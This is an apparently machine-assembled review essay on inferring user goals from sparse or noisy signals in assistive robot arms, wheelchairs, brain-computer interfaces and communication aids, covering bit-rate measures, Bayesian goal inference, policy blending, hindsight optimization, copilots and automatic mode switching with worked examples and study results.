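# Inferring what users want from sparse or noisy signals in assistive robots and communication aids

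## Users who can send only a few imprecise signals

People with severe motor or speech impairments use assistive robots and communication aids to handle objects, get about, use a computer or talk. Many of them can control these machines only through a few slow, imprecise *signals*, such as switch presses, joystick pushes, glances or patterns of brain activity. These signals seldom fully specify the user's *goal*, which is what the user wants to bring about, such as holding a certain cup or saying a certain sentence. Engineers therefore write programs for *goal inference*, which estimate the goal from the signals and their context, usually as a probability for each goal the user might have. These programs can save the user a great deal of effort, but they can also lead the machine to do or say something the user did not want.

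Several conditions leave people able to send only a few imprecise signals. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) lists muscular disease, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy (a movement disorder that begins before or soon after birth). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) adds brainstem stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. A spinal cord injury may spare the face and voice. People with ALS keep losing movement, so a device that suits them now may be useless to them later.

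### Input devices and their rates

The choice of device depends on which movements a person can still make reliably. A switch has two states, and the user can operate it with a finger, a knee or a blink. A sip-and-puff tube distinguishes sucking from blowing. Head and eye trackers turn the direction of the head or gaze into a pointer on a screen or in the room. Many electric wheelchair users already drive with a two-axis joystick, and some can also steer a robot arm with it.

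A brain-computer interface (BCI) works without movement. It measures brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or implanted in the brain, and a program called a *decoder* turns the measurement into a signal such as "left" or "click". *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a patient who had a BCI for seven years, at first as a supplement, and came to rely on it alone after losing the ability to work an eye tracker.

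Placing a robot arm's gripper and turning it the right way takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, but a wheelchair joystick supplies only two. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) calls this mismatch the dimensionality gap. Engineers call each independent way of moving a *degree of freedom*. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues in *Point and Go* (2025), wheelchair-mounted arms have up to seven, while their users' input devices have two or three.

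The standard way to control a robot arm with too few input signals is *mode switching*. The joystick drives two or three of the arm's movements at a time, and a button changes which ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with 11 people without disabilities, who used a three-axis joystick and a seven-degree-of-freedom arm to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With standard mode switching, participants took an average of 111.9 seconds per trial, changed mode 11 times and paused 53 times.

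Scheidemann and colleagues' robot, a four-legged walker with an arm on its back, has nine degrees of freedom, and its operator steers it by mouth. He moves a two-axis joystick with his lips and blows or sucks on four breath channels, one of which only changes the joystick's settings. Blowing and sucking on the other three channels, together with a chin button, provide seven on-off inputs. The team had to use these to control the gripper, switch between walking and reaching, select either of two arm postures and, in competition, switch from one robot to another.

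People who cannot rely on speech use tools and methods called augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts speech at over 150 words a minute and the slower kinds of typed AAC at about 2, so a ten-word reply can take five minutes. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) cites roughly ten words a minute for typing by eye gaze, and *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 to 18 as typical. Weinberg is a full-time AAC user who types on an ordinary phone keyboard, so the term "AAC user" covers people whose communication speeds differ several times over.

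Implanted electrodes have begun to change this. Card and colleagues placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the speech motor cortex of a 45-year-old man with ALS, who then used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours. He averaged 56 words a minute, more than the 36 that *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives for typing on a smartphone. By his own strict rating, 53% of his sentences were exactly right the first time. These results come from one man and required brain surgery, and most users still rely on switches, joysticks, gaze or scalp electrodes.

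### Scarce, noisy and accidental signals

Three separate defects hide behind the phrase "poor input", and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious problem is that each signal carries little information. Even a perfectly reliable switch may convey only yes or no, so the user has to activate it repeatedly. Frisch and colleagues note that users of Nomon, a text-entry program for a single switch, may have to press several times to select one letter or word.

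Noise is a mismatch between the signal the user meant to send and the one that arrives. A tremor or a weak measurement can cause it. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined two EEG decoders that had to identify which of four movements a person was imagining. Each was right in 20 of 57 validation trials, or 35.1%, where guessing would score 25%. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, write that muscle and brain signals vary a good deal both between people and within one person, so a decoder needs repeated tuning.

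Filtering reduces noise but can also obscure real changes in the signal. Jacob (1991), in *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques*, used an eye tracker accurate to one or two degrees, which is about one or two centimetres on a screen at desk distance. The eye also jitters when the user believes it is still. Jacob first smoothed the data with a moving average. This steadied the pointer during fixations, when the eye rests briefly on one spot, but blurred the sudden jumps between them that make gaze fast. He then wrote a program that looked for fixations directly and reported one whenever the gaze had stayed within about half a degree for 100 milliseconds. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) calls the same difficulty in robot control the "action-noise dilemma", because a controller that filters heavily may also suppress a real change in what the user wants.

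Even a perfectly measured signal can be accidental. People look at things in order to see them, so if looking at something also selects it, then "everywhere you look, another command is activated", as Jacob put it. He called this the *Midas touch problem*, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold, and thought it was impossible in general to tell whether a look was meant as a command. The common remedy is to select an item only after the user has looked at it for a set *dwell time*, longer than an ordinary fixation of 200 to 600 milliseconds. A long dwell time prevents false selections, but it is slow and most people find it uncomfortable.

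Even a long, steady gaze can be a misleading sign of what a user wants. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, trace unintended selections to reflexive eye movements, distraction, stress, overlapping objects and inaccurate trackers. They also quote an earlier interview in which a participant looking at the interviewer said their attention was on the bottle behind the interviewer, which a better camera would not reveal.

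### Bits per selection

Engineers compare devices as different as a switch and a brain implant by their *bandwidth*, the number of bits of information the user's signals carry per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Accuracy alone is a poor substitute because it leaves out time and depends on the number of options. Being right half the time is no better than chance with two options, but well above chance with 36. Still, *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) reviewed 72 articles on BCIs for communication and found that 38 reported only accuracy.

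The standard formula in BCI research, which bears the name of Jonathan Wolpaw, gives the bits per selection:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options and P is the probability that the device picks the one the user meant. The term log₂ N is the uncertainty before the selection. The other two terms, which are zero or negative, subtract the uncertainty that possible errors leave behind. Dividing B by the seconds a selection takes gives bits per second. In *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, the user can pick one of ten targets every four seconds, so even without errors the rate cannot exceed log₂ 10 / 4, or 0.83 bits per second.

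Suppose the user of a robot arm wants one of three cups on a table. A decoder picks the right cup with probability 0.6 and each wrong cup with probability 0.2. With N = 3 and P = 0.6, the formula gives 1.58 − 0.44 − 0.93, or about 0.21 bits per signal. Identifying the cup with certainty would take 1.58 bits, so the user would need to send at least eight signals, even though the decoder is right more often than not. The EEG decoders that Kim and colleagues examined provide far less information. With four options and 35.1% accuracy, they give about 0.04 bits per signal.

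Measured rates vary widely. *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard* reports a test in which 61 people spelled a phrase by looking at flickering boxes while electrodes on the scalp picked up the brain's response to the flicker. One participant reached 29.5 bits a minute without an error, while another reached 9.7 at 89% accuracy. The man with implanted electrodes moved a cursor at 2.90 bits per second, or 174 bits a minute, about six times the faster participant's rate.

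*Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* lists the formula's assumptions, which do not hold in real use: selections are independent, all options are equally likely, and errors fall evenly on the wrong options. Letters in a word are not independent, and Kim and colleagues point out that EEG decoders confuse imagined movements of the left and right hands more readily than those of the feet and tongue. Corrections also distort the bit rate. If two people produce the same error-free text, the slower one can have the higher bit rate. The bit rate is a fair measure of how little information a signal carries, but it is less useful for predicting how well a person will get on with the device.

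### From signals to a probable goal

A program can add up weak signals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the program gives a goal before the signal arrives. P(signal | goal) is the chance that a user with that goal would produce this signal. The program multiplies the two for every goal and rescales the products so that they sum to one, and the result serves as the prior for the next signal. If the three cups start out equally likely, the probabilities develop like this:

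| Signals so far | Cup A | Cup B | Cup C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A, A, B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Each "A" triples the odds of cup A against cup B, and each "B" cuts them to a third. The order makes no difference, so "B, A, A" would also end at 0.69, because the calculation assumes that the goal is fixed and the signals are independent, as Kim and colleagues do in their analysis. It therefore cannot distinguish a user who switched from cup A to cup B at the third signal from one whose decoder misread that signal.

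Equal priors are also a choice. If the program has learned that this user nearly always takes cup A, and starts from probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a single "B" lowers cup A's probability only to 0.67. Cup A therefore stays far ahead even though the user asked for cup B and the decoder read the request correctly.

With an EEG decoder, engineers can measure P(signal | goal) by asking a person to think of each option many times and counting the errors. A joystick offers no such table, since people push it in endlessly many ways. What takes its place is a model of the user, most often the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model, in which better actions are likelier but never certain:

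P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × R(action, goal))

R scores how well the action serves the goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines R as the distance the action gains toward the object minus a penalty for effort. The number β sets how closely behaviour follows the scores. When β is zero, the user acts at random, and as β grows without limit, the user always picks the best action (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

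Suppose the user pushes toward one of the three cups, and a push toward the wanted cup scores one point more than a push toward either of the others. With β = 1.1, the user pushes the right way with probability 0.6 and each wrong way with probability 0.2, the same figures as the decoder's. With β = 2.2, the right push has probability 0.82, and one push makes the program as certain as two did with β = 1.1. β therefore has to suit the person, because a program tuned to a steady hand will treat the pushes of a shaky one as much stronger evidence than they are. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) mentions one remedy, which is to estimate β from the user's own inputs.

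The model has faults that no value of β can fix. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, both equally good. If the program lists one path on the left and three near-identical ones on the right, the model gives going left a probability of 0.25 when it should be 0.5. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the broader objection that people fail to act optimally in more ways than random noise can describe. For example, if a user's arm always drifts to the left, the errors do not cancel out over many pushes, and a program that models them as random will assign a steadily higher probability to the wrong cup.

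The program must decide what the arm should do while it is unsure which cup the user wants. After "A, A, B", it gives cup A a probability of 0.69, even though the last signal was "B". If the arm sets off for cup A, it will be wrong about three times in ten. Waiting means the user must send more signals, and many users find each one tiring.

Researchers have taken four approaches. In *shared control*, or shared autonomy, the arm acts on the estimate by helping the user toward the most likely goal. The program blends its command with the user's according to an *arbitration weight*, which is the machine's share of the movement. Advocates of *direct control* would have the machine carry out only the user's signals, and they work on making the controls easier to steer with. Others have the machine present the likely goals as choices and act only on the one the user confirms. Still others drop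 the estimate and look for help that is useful whichever cup the user wants, such as keeping all three within easy reach.

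## The case for inferring the goal and helping toward it

Someone whose signals are too poor to steer a robot arm may still be able to show which object the arm should fetch. This is the strongest argument for goal inference, because choosing takes far less information than steering. If reaching a cup takes 20 corrections, each in one of six equally likely directions, the user must supply 20 × log₂ 6, or about 52 bits. Choosing one of three cups takes 1.58 bits. At the 0.21 bits per signal from the earlier three-cup example, steering needs at least 240 signals and choosing needs eight.

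A camera and a motion planner can supply what the user's signal leaves out. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out that people mostly move toward one of a few targets, such as buttons on a screen or objects on a table, and that the target largely determines the movement.

There is evidence that steering an assistive arm can be too hard in practice. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews with people who own such arms. Eating without help is among the most important uses of an assistive arm, but the owners generally did not try it because it took too much effort. The usual worry about losing control is weaker when someone cannot do a task at all under direct control, because the help takes away nothing the person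 had.

### Policy blending

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave this approach its best-known form in a 2013 article, *A policy-blending formalism for shared control*. In *policy blending*, a program predicts the user's goal, plans a movement toward it and mixes that movement with the user's command, repeating this many times a second.

To predict the goal, the program compares the arm's path so far with an efficient path to each object. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, used a version of the calculation that amounts to measuring a detour:

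detour = path so far + shortest way from here to the goal − shortest way from the start to the goal

P(path | goal) = exp(−detour)

This is the noisily rational model again, with penalties for detours in place of scores. Suppose the hand has travelled 30 centimetres. Cup A was 45 centimetres from the start and is now 20 away, so the detour to reach it is 30 + 20 − 45 = 5 centimetres. Cup B was 50 centimetres from the start and is now 40 away, so its detour is 20 centimetres. If every 10 centimetres of detour adds one unit of penalty, the two likelihoods are exp(−0.5) and exp(−2), or 0.61 and 0.14. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives cup A a probability of 0.82 and cup B 0.18.

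The planner then takes cup A as the goal, picks a way to grasp it and works out the velocity that would bring the hand there. The arm executes a weighted average:

executed command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

The arbitration weight α, which is the machine's share of control, rises with the program's confidence. In the version that Javdani and colleagues later tested, confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a fixed limit. If D is 20 centimetres and α equals the confidence, the user steers alone until the hand is 20 centimetres from a target. At 15 centimetres α is 0.25, and at 5 centimetres it is 0.75. The user therefore has the most control while the goal is unclear and gets the most help during the final alignment.

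Muelling and colleagues added two safeguards. They set a minimum share for the user, which they could adjust to the person's abilities. They also raised the user's share whenever the two commands differed greatly, so that the user could break away from a wrong guess.

Many older methods are special cases of the formula. For example, *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that α jumps from 0 to 1 in a machine that takes over completely once it is confident. According to Javdani and colleagues, blending became one of the most widely used methods because it is simple, needs little computing and worked well in experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* still described it in 2025 as a frequent starting point.

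### When two safe commands make a crash

Suppose an obstacle is between the hand and the cup. The user steers 30 degrees to the left of it and the machine plans a path 30 degrees to the right, at the same speed. Either path would reach the cup. With α at 0.5, the sideways movements cancel and the arm drives straight into the obstacle. If the obstacle spans 10 degrees on each side of the centre line, any α between about 0.35 and 0.65 causes a collision. An α that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 must pass through that range.

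This crash happens because two decisions are combined without checking the result. Better goal inference would not prevent it, since the machine has the right cup. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) used a joint probability distribution to describe what the user and the machine might each do, and showed that averaging their choices, or linear blending, follows from it only if the model of each has a single peak. If a person could pass an obstacle on either side, the model of that person has two peaks, and the average falls between them, where the obstacle stands. Trautman also proved that blending is in general suboptimal when agreement with the user, safety and efficiency are considered together. The alternative is to search the joint distribution for one movement that does well on all three, a method other researchers have since applied to wheelchairs.

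Some commands cannot be averaged, such as those of a wheelchair that accepts only "up" and "right". *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* solves this by mixing probabilities instead. With α at 0.3, the chair would follow the user's "up" seven times in ten and the machine's "right" three times in ten. Each move then comes from either the user or the machine, but a series of moves can still trace a path that neither planned.

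Blending also helps only once the program has a confident prediction of the user's goal, which in a cluttered scene may not happen until the user has done most of the task. This weakness matters more to people with poor signals.

### Help before the goal is certain

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell observed that a machine can often help without knowing the user's goal. If three cups are at the far end of a table, moving the robot's hand toward that end helps whichever cup the user wants.

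They therefore treated the goal as a hidden part of the situation and had the machine choose the action with the lowest expected remaining cost. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions that someone must make without seeing everything that matters. Let x be the arm's position, u the user's command, a the machine's command and b(g) the current probability of goal g. C_g is the cost of one step, such as the time it takes. V_g(x) is the remaining cost from position x if the machine knows that the goal is g and acts as well as possible. For a known goal, the total cost of an action is its immediate cost plus what remains afterwards:

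Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + E[V_g(x′)]

Here x′ is the position after both commands have taken effect, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

When the goal is unknown, the machine needs a single strategy π that does well on average:

V(b) = min over π of Σ b(g) × V_g^π(x)

V_g^π(x) is the remaining cost under strategy π if the goal is g. Finding the best π is generally infeasible for continuous movements, because it must provide for every signal the user might send later and for how each would change the probabilities. *Hindsight optimization*, also called QMDP, avoids the difficulty by swapping the minimum and the sum:

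V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) × [min over π of V_g^π(x)] = Σ b(g) × V_g(x)

Each goal now has its own best strategy, as if someone were going to announce the goal a moment later. That is too optimistic. Suppose the hand is midway between two equally likely cups, 20 centimetres from each, and moves at 10 centimetres a second. If it received no further signal and had to try the cups in turn, it would need two seconds when the first guess was right and six when it was wrong, or four on average. The swapped formula gives two. It can never exceed the true cost, but it is easy to compute, and it leads to a simple rule for choosing an action:

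Q_HS(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

The machine scores each possible action for every goal, weights the scores by the probabilities and takes the action with the lowest total.

In an example with three cups, the middle cup is 60 centimetres in front of the hand and the others are 20 centimetres to either side of that cup. Moving forward 10 centimetres brings the hand 10 centimetres closer to the middle cup and 9.4 closer to each of the others. If all three cups are equally likely to be the goal, the move brings the hand an average of 9.6 centimetres closer to it, out of a possible 10, so the machine moves forward at once. A blending program with no confidence in any goal would leave the whole distance to the user.

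When the hand is midway between two equally likely cups, a move toward one is a move away from the other, so the expected saving is zero and the machine stays still. Between these extremes, the amount of help depends on the probabilities. After the signals "A, A, B" in the earlier example, cup A has a probability of 0.69 and the other two share 0.31. If cup A is on the left and the others are on the right, the machine moves the hand left at 0.38 of full speed, the difference between the two probabilities. In Javdani and colleagues' version, the machine's movement is added to the user's, so a full push to the right would still move the hand right.

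If the program infers the user's goal from the arm's path, it also counts its own contribution to that path as evidence. When it moves the arm toward cup A, the movement raises its estimate that the user wants cup A, so it moves the arm there faster. To avoid this feedback, Javdani and colleagues updated the probabilities from the user's commands alone. The detour formula can produce the same feedback because it uses the whole path, including any part the machine produced.

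Hindsight optimization also answers the averaging objection in principle, because the machine evaluates the position that both commands will produce together and can penalize a collision whatever the goal. But the version Javdani and colleagues used had no obstacle term in its cost function, so their experiments did not test this.

A more doubtful assumption is that information about the goal will arrive without the robot seeking it. An optimal solution to the POMDP would sometimes move the hand to where the user's next push would reveal more about the goal. Hindsight optimization never does this, because it assumes the goal is about to become known. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since users find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. They also assume that the user gives input continuously, which is reasonable with a joystick. But someone who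 can press a switch only every few seconds gives the machine much less information, and a well-timed question might then be worth the interruption.

### Faster grasping, mixed ratings

Javdani and colleagues compared their method, hindsight optimization, with blending in two studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

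Participants did not prefer hindsight optimization. When asked whether they would like to use each method, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1 on a seven-point scale. When they had to choose between the two, the average was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few people, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One participant noticed that hindsight optimization was faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

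The recordings suggest a reason for the split. Some of those who liked the new method let the arm do most of the moving and pushed only to correct it. One of them never used one of the three directions of movement, because the arm was already moving in that direction toward all the objects. People who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, as though it was following a different plan from theirs.

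Grasping with two joysticks is easy, so the team moved to a harder task with equipment closer to what disabled people use. Twenty-three people without disabilities lined up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a commercial assistive arm and a two-axis joystick that they switched between three modes. Each person tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite. The analysis covers 22 of them.

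Blending did not differ significantly from direct control in success, time or number of mode switches. The blending program took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and assisted for only 31% of the time. The difficult part, turning the fork to point downward, came at the start, before the program began to help. Hindsight optimization turned the fork and moved it toward all three bites from the beginning. It was significantly faster than both blending and direct control and had a higher success rate, and eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes with it.

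These results count against waiting until the program is confident before helping, but they depend partly on how it measured confidence. The program set confidence to zero beyond a fixed distance from any bite, so help could not start early. With a larger distance, help would have started sooner, but the program would also have given more help toward the wrong bite.

This time participants liked hindsight optimization more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control. They also finished sooner and did less work with hindsight optimization than with direct control, but there was no significant difference in how much they liked the two or how they ranked them. Full autonomy was the fastest mode, but many disliked it because it ignored which bite they wanted.

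In the study, the assistance also caused a problem when the camera slightly misjudged the position of a bite. Some users tried to correct the fork, but the robot kept moving it back. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such a struggle and reduce its assistance.

### Implanted electrodes and a robot arm

All the participants in those studies could have done the task by hand. Muelling and colleagues had earlier tested assistance with two people who could not. Both were tetraplegic (paralysed in all four limbs) and had electrodes implanted in the brain, one for two and a half years and the other for two months. The decoder let them control four degrees of freedom, three to move the robot's hand and one to open and close it, while the robot arm had seven.

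The main task came from a standard test for people recovering from a stroke. The participant had two minutes to grasp a block or ball and carry it to a raised platform. The team compared assistance with direct control and did not tell participants which one they were using.

Neither participant completed a trial under direct control. The first usually grasped the object but dropped it or could not hold the arm steady, and the second never grasped anything. With assistance, the first completed 13 of 15 trials and the second 8 of 15. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first participant's average difficulty rating fell from 8.8 to 2.4, and the second's fell from 7.8 to 3.2.

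Much of the help had little to do with guessing which object the participant wanted, because there was only one on the table, but the program did have to choose a grasp. It defined a cone in front of each possible grasp, along the hand's proper direction of approach, and guided the hand only inside the cone so that it never pulled the hand backward through the object. It also shaped the fingers, blocked any command to close them too early, and kept squeezing until it received a strong signal to let go. A decoder that switches rapidly between "hold" and "release" will drop things even if the goal is obvious, and maintaining the grip prevents this without any inference.

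The benefit was less consistent in a second task. The first participant had two minutes to move a block across the table as many times as possible, while the experimenter put it back after each transfer. In one session the participant made 7, 2 and 6 transfers with assistance and 4, 6 and 2 without. The arm had blocked the camera's view, or the participant had moved the block before the program could locate it. The team then filtered the release signal and asked the participant to wait for the camera. In the next session the participant made 4 and 7 transfers with assistance and 1 and 0 without.

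The same participant also opened a door four times, although the decoder provided no way to rotate the hand. Once the program detected a grasp on the handle, it turned the handle and converted the participant's commands into movement along the door's arc. In two other attempts, the program turned the handle, but the participant could not produce the backward command needed to pull the door open.

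### Copilots for scalp electrodes

Most people will not have brain surgery to control a robot arm, and electrodes on the scalp pick up a much poorer signal than implanted ones. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Lee and colleagues asked whether a program that helps the user, which they call a *copilot*, could make up for the poorer signal.

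Three of the four participants had no disability, and the fourth had a complete spinal cord injury at chest level. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a statement from the team's engineering school, describes him as paralysed from the waist down. Such an injury leaves the arms and hands working, so he could have used an ordinary mouse or joystick. His results show what scalp signals from attempted leg movements can do, but they don't establish how well the signals would work for a person with no usable hands.

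He moved the cursor left or right by attempting to move his left or right leg, up by attempting to move both, and down by keeping still. The other participants actually moved their hands and feet. A cap with 64 electrodes recorded brain activity, and a neural network extracted features that distinguished the four actions. A Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the previous estimate, turned those features into cursor velocity. The team kept adjusting the filter to follow slow drifts in the signal.

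Eye movements could have confounded the experiment, because they produce strong electrical signals at the scalp and a user who wants the cursor to go left usually looks left. So during training the team paired actions with unrelated places on the screen, for instance asking for a left-leg movement while the target was at the upper right. Afterwards they tried to recover the target's position from the network's features and were right 8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The decoder therefore seems to have relied on movement signals and not on gaze.

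In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold the cursor on it for half a second. The copilot received the positions of all eight targets and the centre, but not which target was the goal. Its only other inputs were the cursor's position and the decoded velocity. It had learned from simulated users to give each target a strength between 0 and 1. Each target then attracted the cursor like an electric charge, more strongly at close range. The program multiplied the decoded velocity by 0.6 and the copilot's velocity by 0.3, then added the two. These weights were fixed, so greater confidence strengthened the pull instead of increasing α.

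According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the published paper reports that the copilot increased targets reached per minute 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant and 2.1-fold for the others. The preprint reported 4.3-fold and 2.3-fold. Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time until the cursor first touched the target, but it cut the median time spent getting the cursor to stay there from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

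The robot arm's copilot was even simpler. A camera and an object detector located four coloured blocks and four crosses on a table, and the participant steered the hand above them in two dimensions. The arm picked up any block that the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of, and put it down when the hand came that close to any cross. The copilot did not estimate which block the participant wanted, so the arm could pick up the wrong one just because the hand passed over it, a new form of the Midas touch problem. In the paralysed participant's earlier trials, an additional rule used his steering direction. It led to three errors, and the team relied on distance alone in later trials.

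His best-known result comes from moving all four blocks to assigned crosses in a prescribed order. He ended with 93% of them in the right place and took a median of 392 seconds. The other participants placed every block correctly in a median of 136 seconds. Everyone could correct mistakes along the way, so we can tell little from the 93% about how often he got it right the first time.

In a simpler task, he had to move one block to one cross. He had 40 seconds of steering time for each half, and touching a wrong block or cross counted as failure. Without the copilot, he had to hold the hand in roughly the same place for four seconds to trigger a grasp. According to the published supplement, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. So the copilot let him complete a task he hadn't managed without it, though he still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

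In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández called the work a preliminary proof of concept. It involved only one patient, and its tasks did not imitate daily life.

### How much the user's signal contributed

A copilot that knows where all the targets are might succeed with very little help from the user. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the user's signal with random input, or none, and counting how often the copilot reaches the right target. Neither Lee and colleagues' preprint nor the published supplement reports such a condition. Comparing results with and without the copilot shows how much the copilot added, but not how much the user's signal contributed.

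Some of the experiments contain a substitute, in which the team picks the correct object at random and does not tell the machine. A machine that ignores the user can then be right only by luck. In the single-block task, it would choose the right block and the right cross one time in four each, so it would succeed on at most one attempt in 16 on average. Muelling and colleagues ran a similar test with their second participant, who had to grasp whichever of two blocks the experimenter named.

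| Test, with assistance | Successes expected from luck | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, implanted electrodes | about 18 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Four blocks and four crosses, scalp electrodes, paralysed participant | at most 2 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| The same task, three participants without disabilities | at most 5 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

In all three cases the choice must have come largely from the user. Of the four failures with implanted electrodes, only one was due to a wrong guess about which block the participant wanted.

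The same calculation isn't possible for the cursor task. A trial ended only when the cursor had held the right target or 24 seconds had passed, so a copilot that pulled the cursor from one target to the next could eventually have reached the right one. The copilot did not significantly change the time to the first touch, which suggests that the participants were doing much of the steering toward the target. But it also made their paths straighter, and without a run on random input nobody can say how much of the 3.9-fold gain came from the copilot.

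In the feeding study, hindsight optimization moves the arm toward the position with the lowest expected cost, so the fork would turn downward and approach the food even if the user never touched the joystick. The machine can do this part well because it is the same for every bite, which leaves the user to choose which bite to take.

A copilot cannot make up for a signal that carries no information about the user's choice. Lee and colleagues also tried their decoder on two other people with paralysed legs, for one day each. It could not reliably distinguish their attempted leg movements, and the team did not test either person with a copilot or look for other movements that might have worked better. The reported gains therefore come from people whose signals were already usable.

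Better signals weaken the case for inference. The man in Card and colleagues' study controlled his own computer through implanted electrodes and kept a full-time job. A person who can communicate that much can control much of what a device does directly, and has less reason to accept its guess about what they want.

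## The case for leaving the steering to the user

The user of an assistive arm already knows the goal. A program that has to infer it may guess wrong, and the user then has to use scarce signals to undo the mistake. Advocates of direct control would rather improve the controls so that each push of the joystick does more of what the user intends.

Goal inference usually needs a list of possible goals, and many everyday goals don't fit on one. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) point out that a cook may want to put something down anywhere on a shelf, or pour any amount of water. People also change their minds. In a 2016 study by Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, some participants decided to grasp an object somewhere else when the arm was already moving.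 According to Farhadi and colleagues, programs that learn to recognise intentions from data also struggle with intentions that were missing from the data. Someone who steers the arm can do any of these things without telling the machine in advance.

Better controls can also reduce the information steering requires. The earlier estimate of 52 bits for reaching a cup assumed 20 corrections, each in one of six directions. If the user could reach it with eight corrections, each in one of four directions, 16 bits would be enough.

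### The cost of changing modes

Herlant and colleagues interviewed three people who used a robot arm at home every day. The users found it slow to change modes and hard to remember which mode the arm was in. The team then asked six people without disabilities to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar with a similar arm. Changing modes took up 17.4% of their time. They averaged more than 100 changes in about half an hour, but didn't get significantly quicker at making them.

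To solve this, the team had the robot change modes by itself. They tested the idea on a simulated robot that moved around a computer screen, horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other. The program assigned a time to each key press and mode change, then used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the fastest route, to work out how quickly the robot could reach the goal from every position in either mode. Whenever the robot entered a region where the other mode was quicker, the program switched to it.

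A longer route can be quicker if it needs fewer mode changes. If a tunnel saves five seconds of movement but needs three extra mode changes of two seconds each, going around it is one second faster. People seem to weigh routes similarly. With a delay added to each mode change, some participants stopped using a diagonal tunnel and took the longer way around. Participants were in the time-optimal mode 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the map.

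Thirteen people then tried automatic switching and preferred it to switching by hand (p = 0.004), but they were no faster. Herlant and colleagues were not surprised, since the program spared people the decision but switched roughly where they would have anyway. The program also had to know the goal, and the search becomes impractical for an arm with six or seven degrees of freedom.

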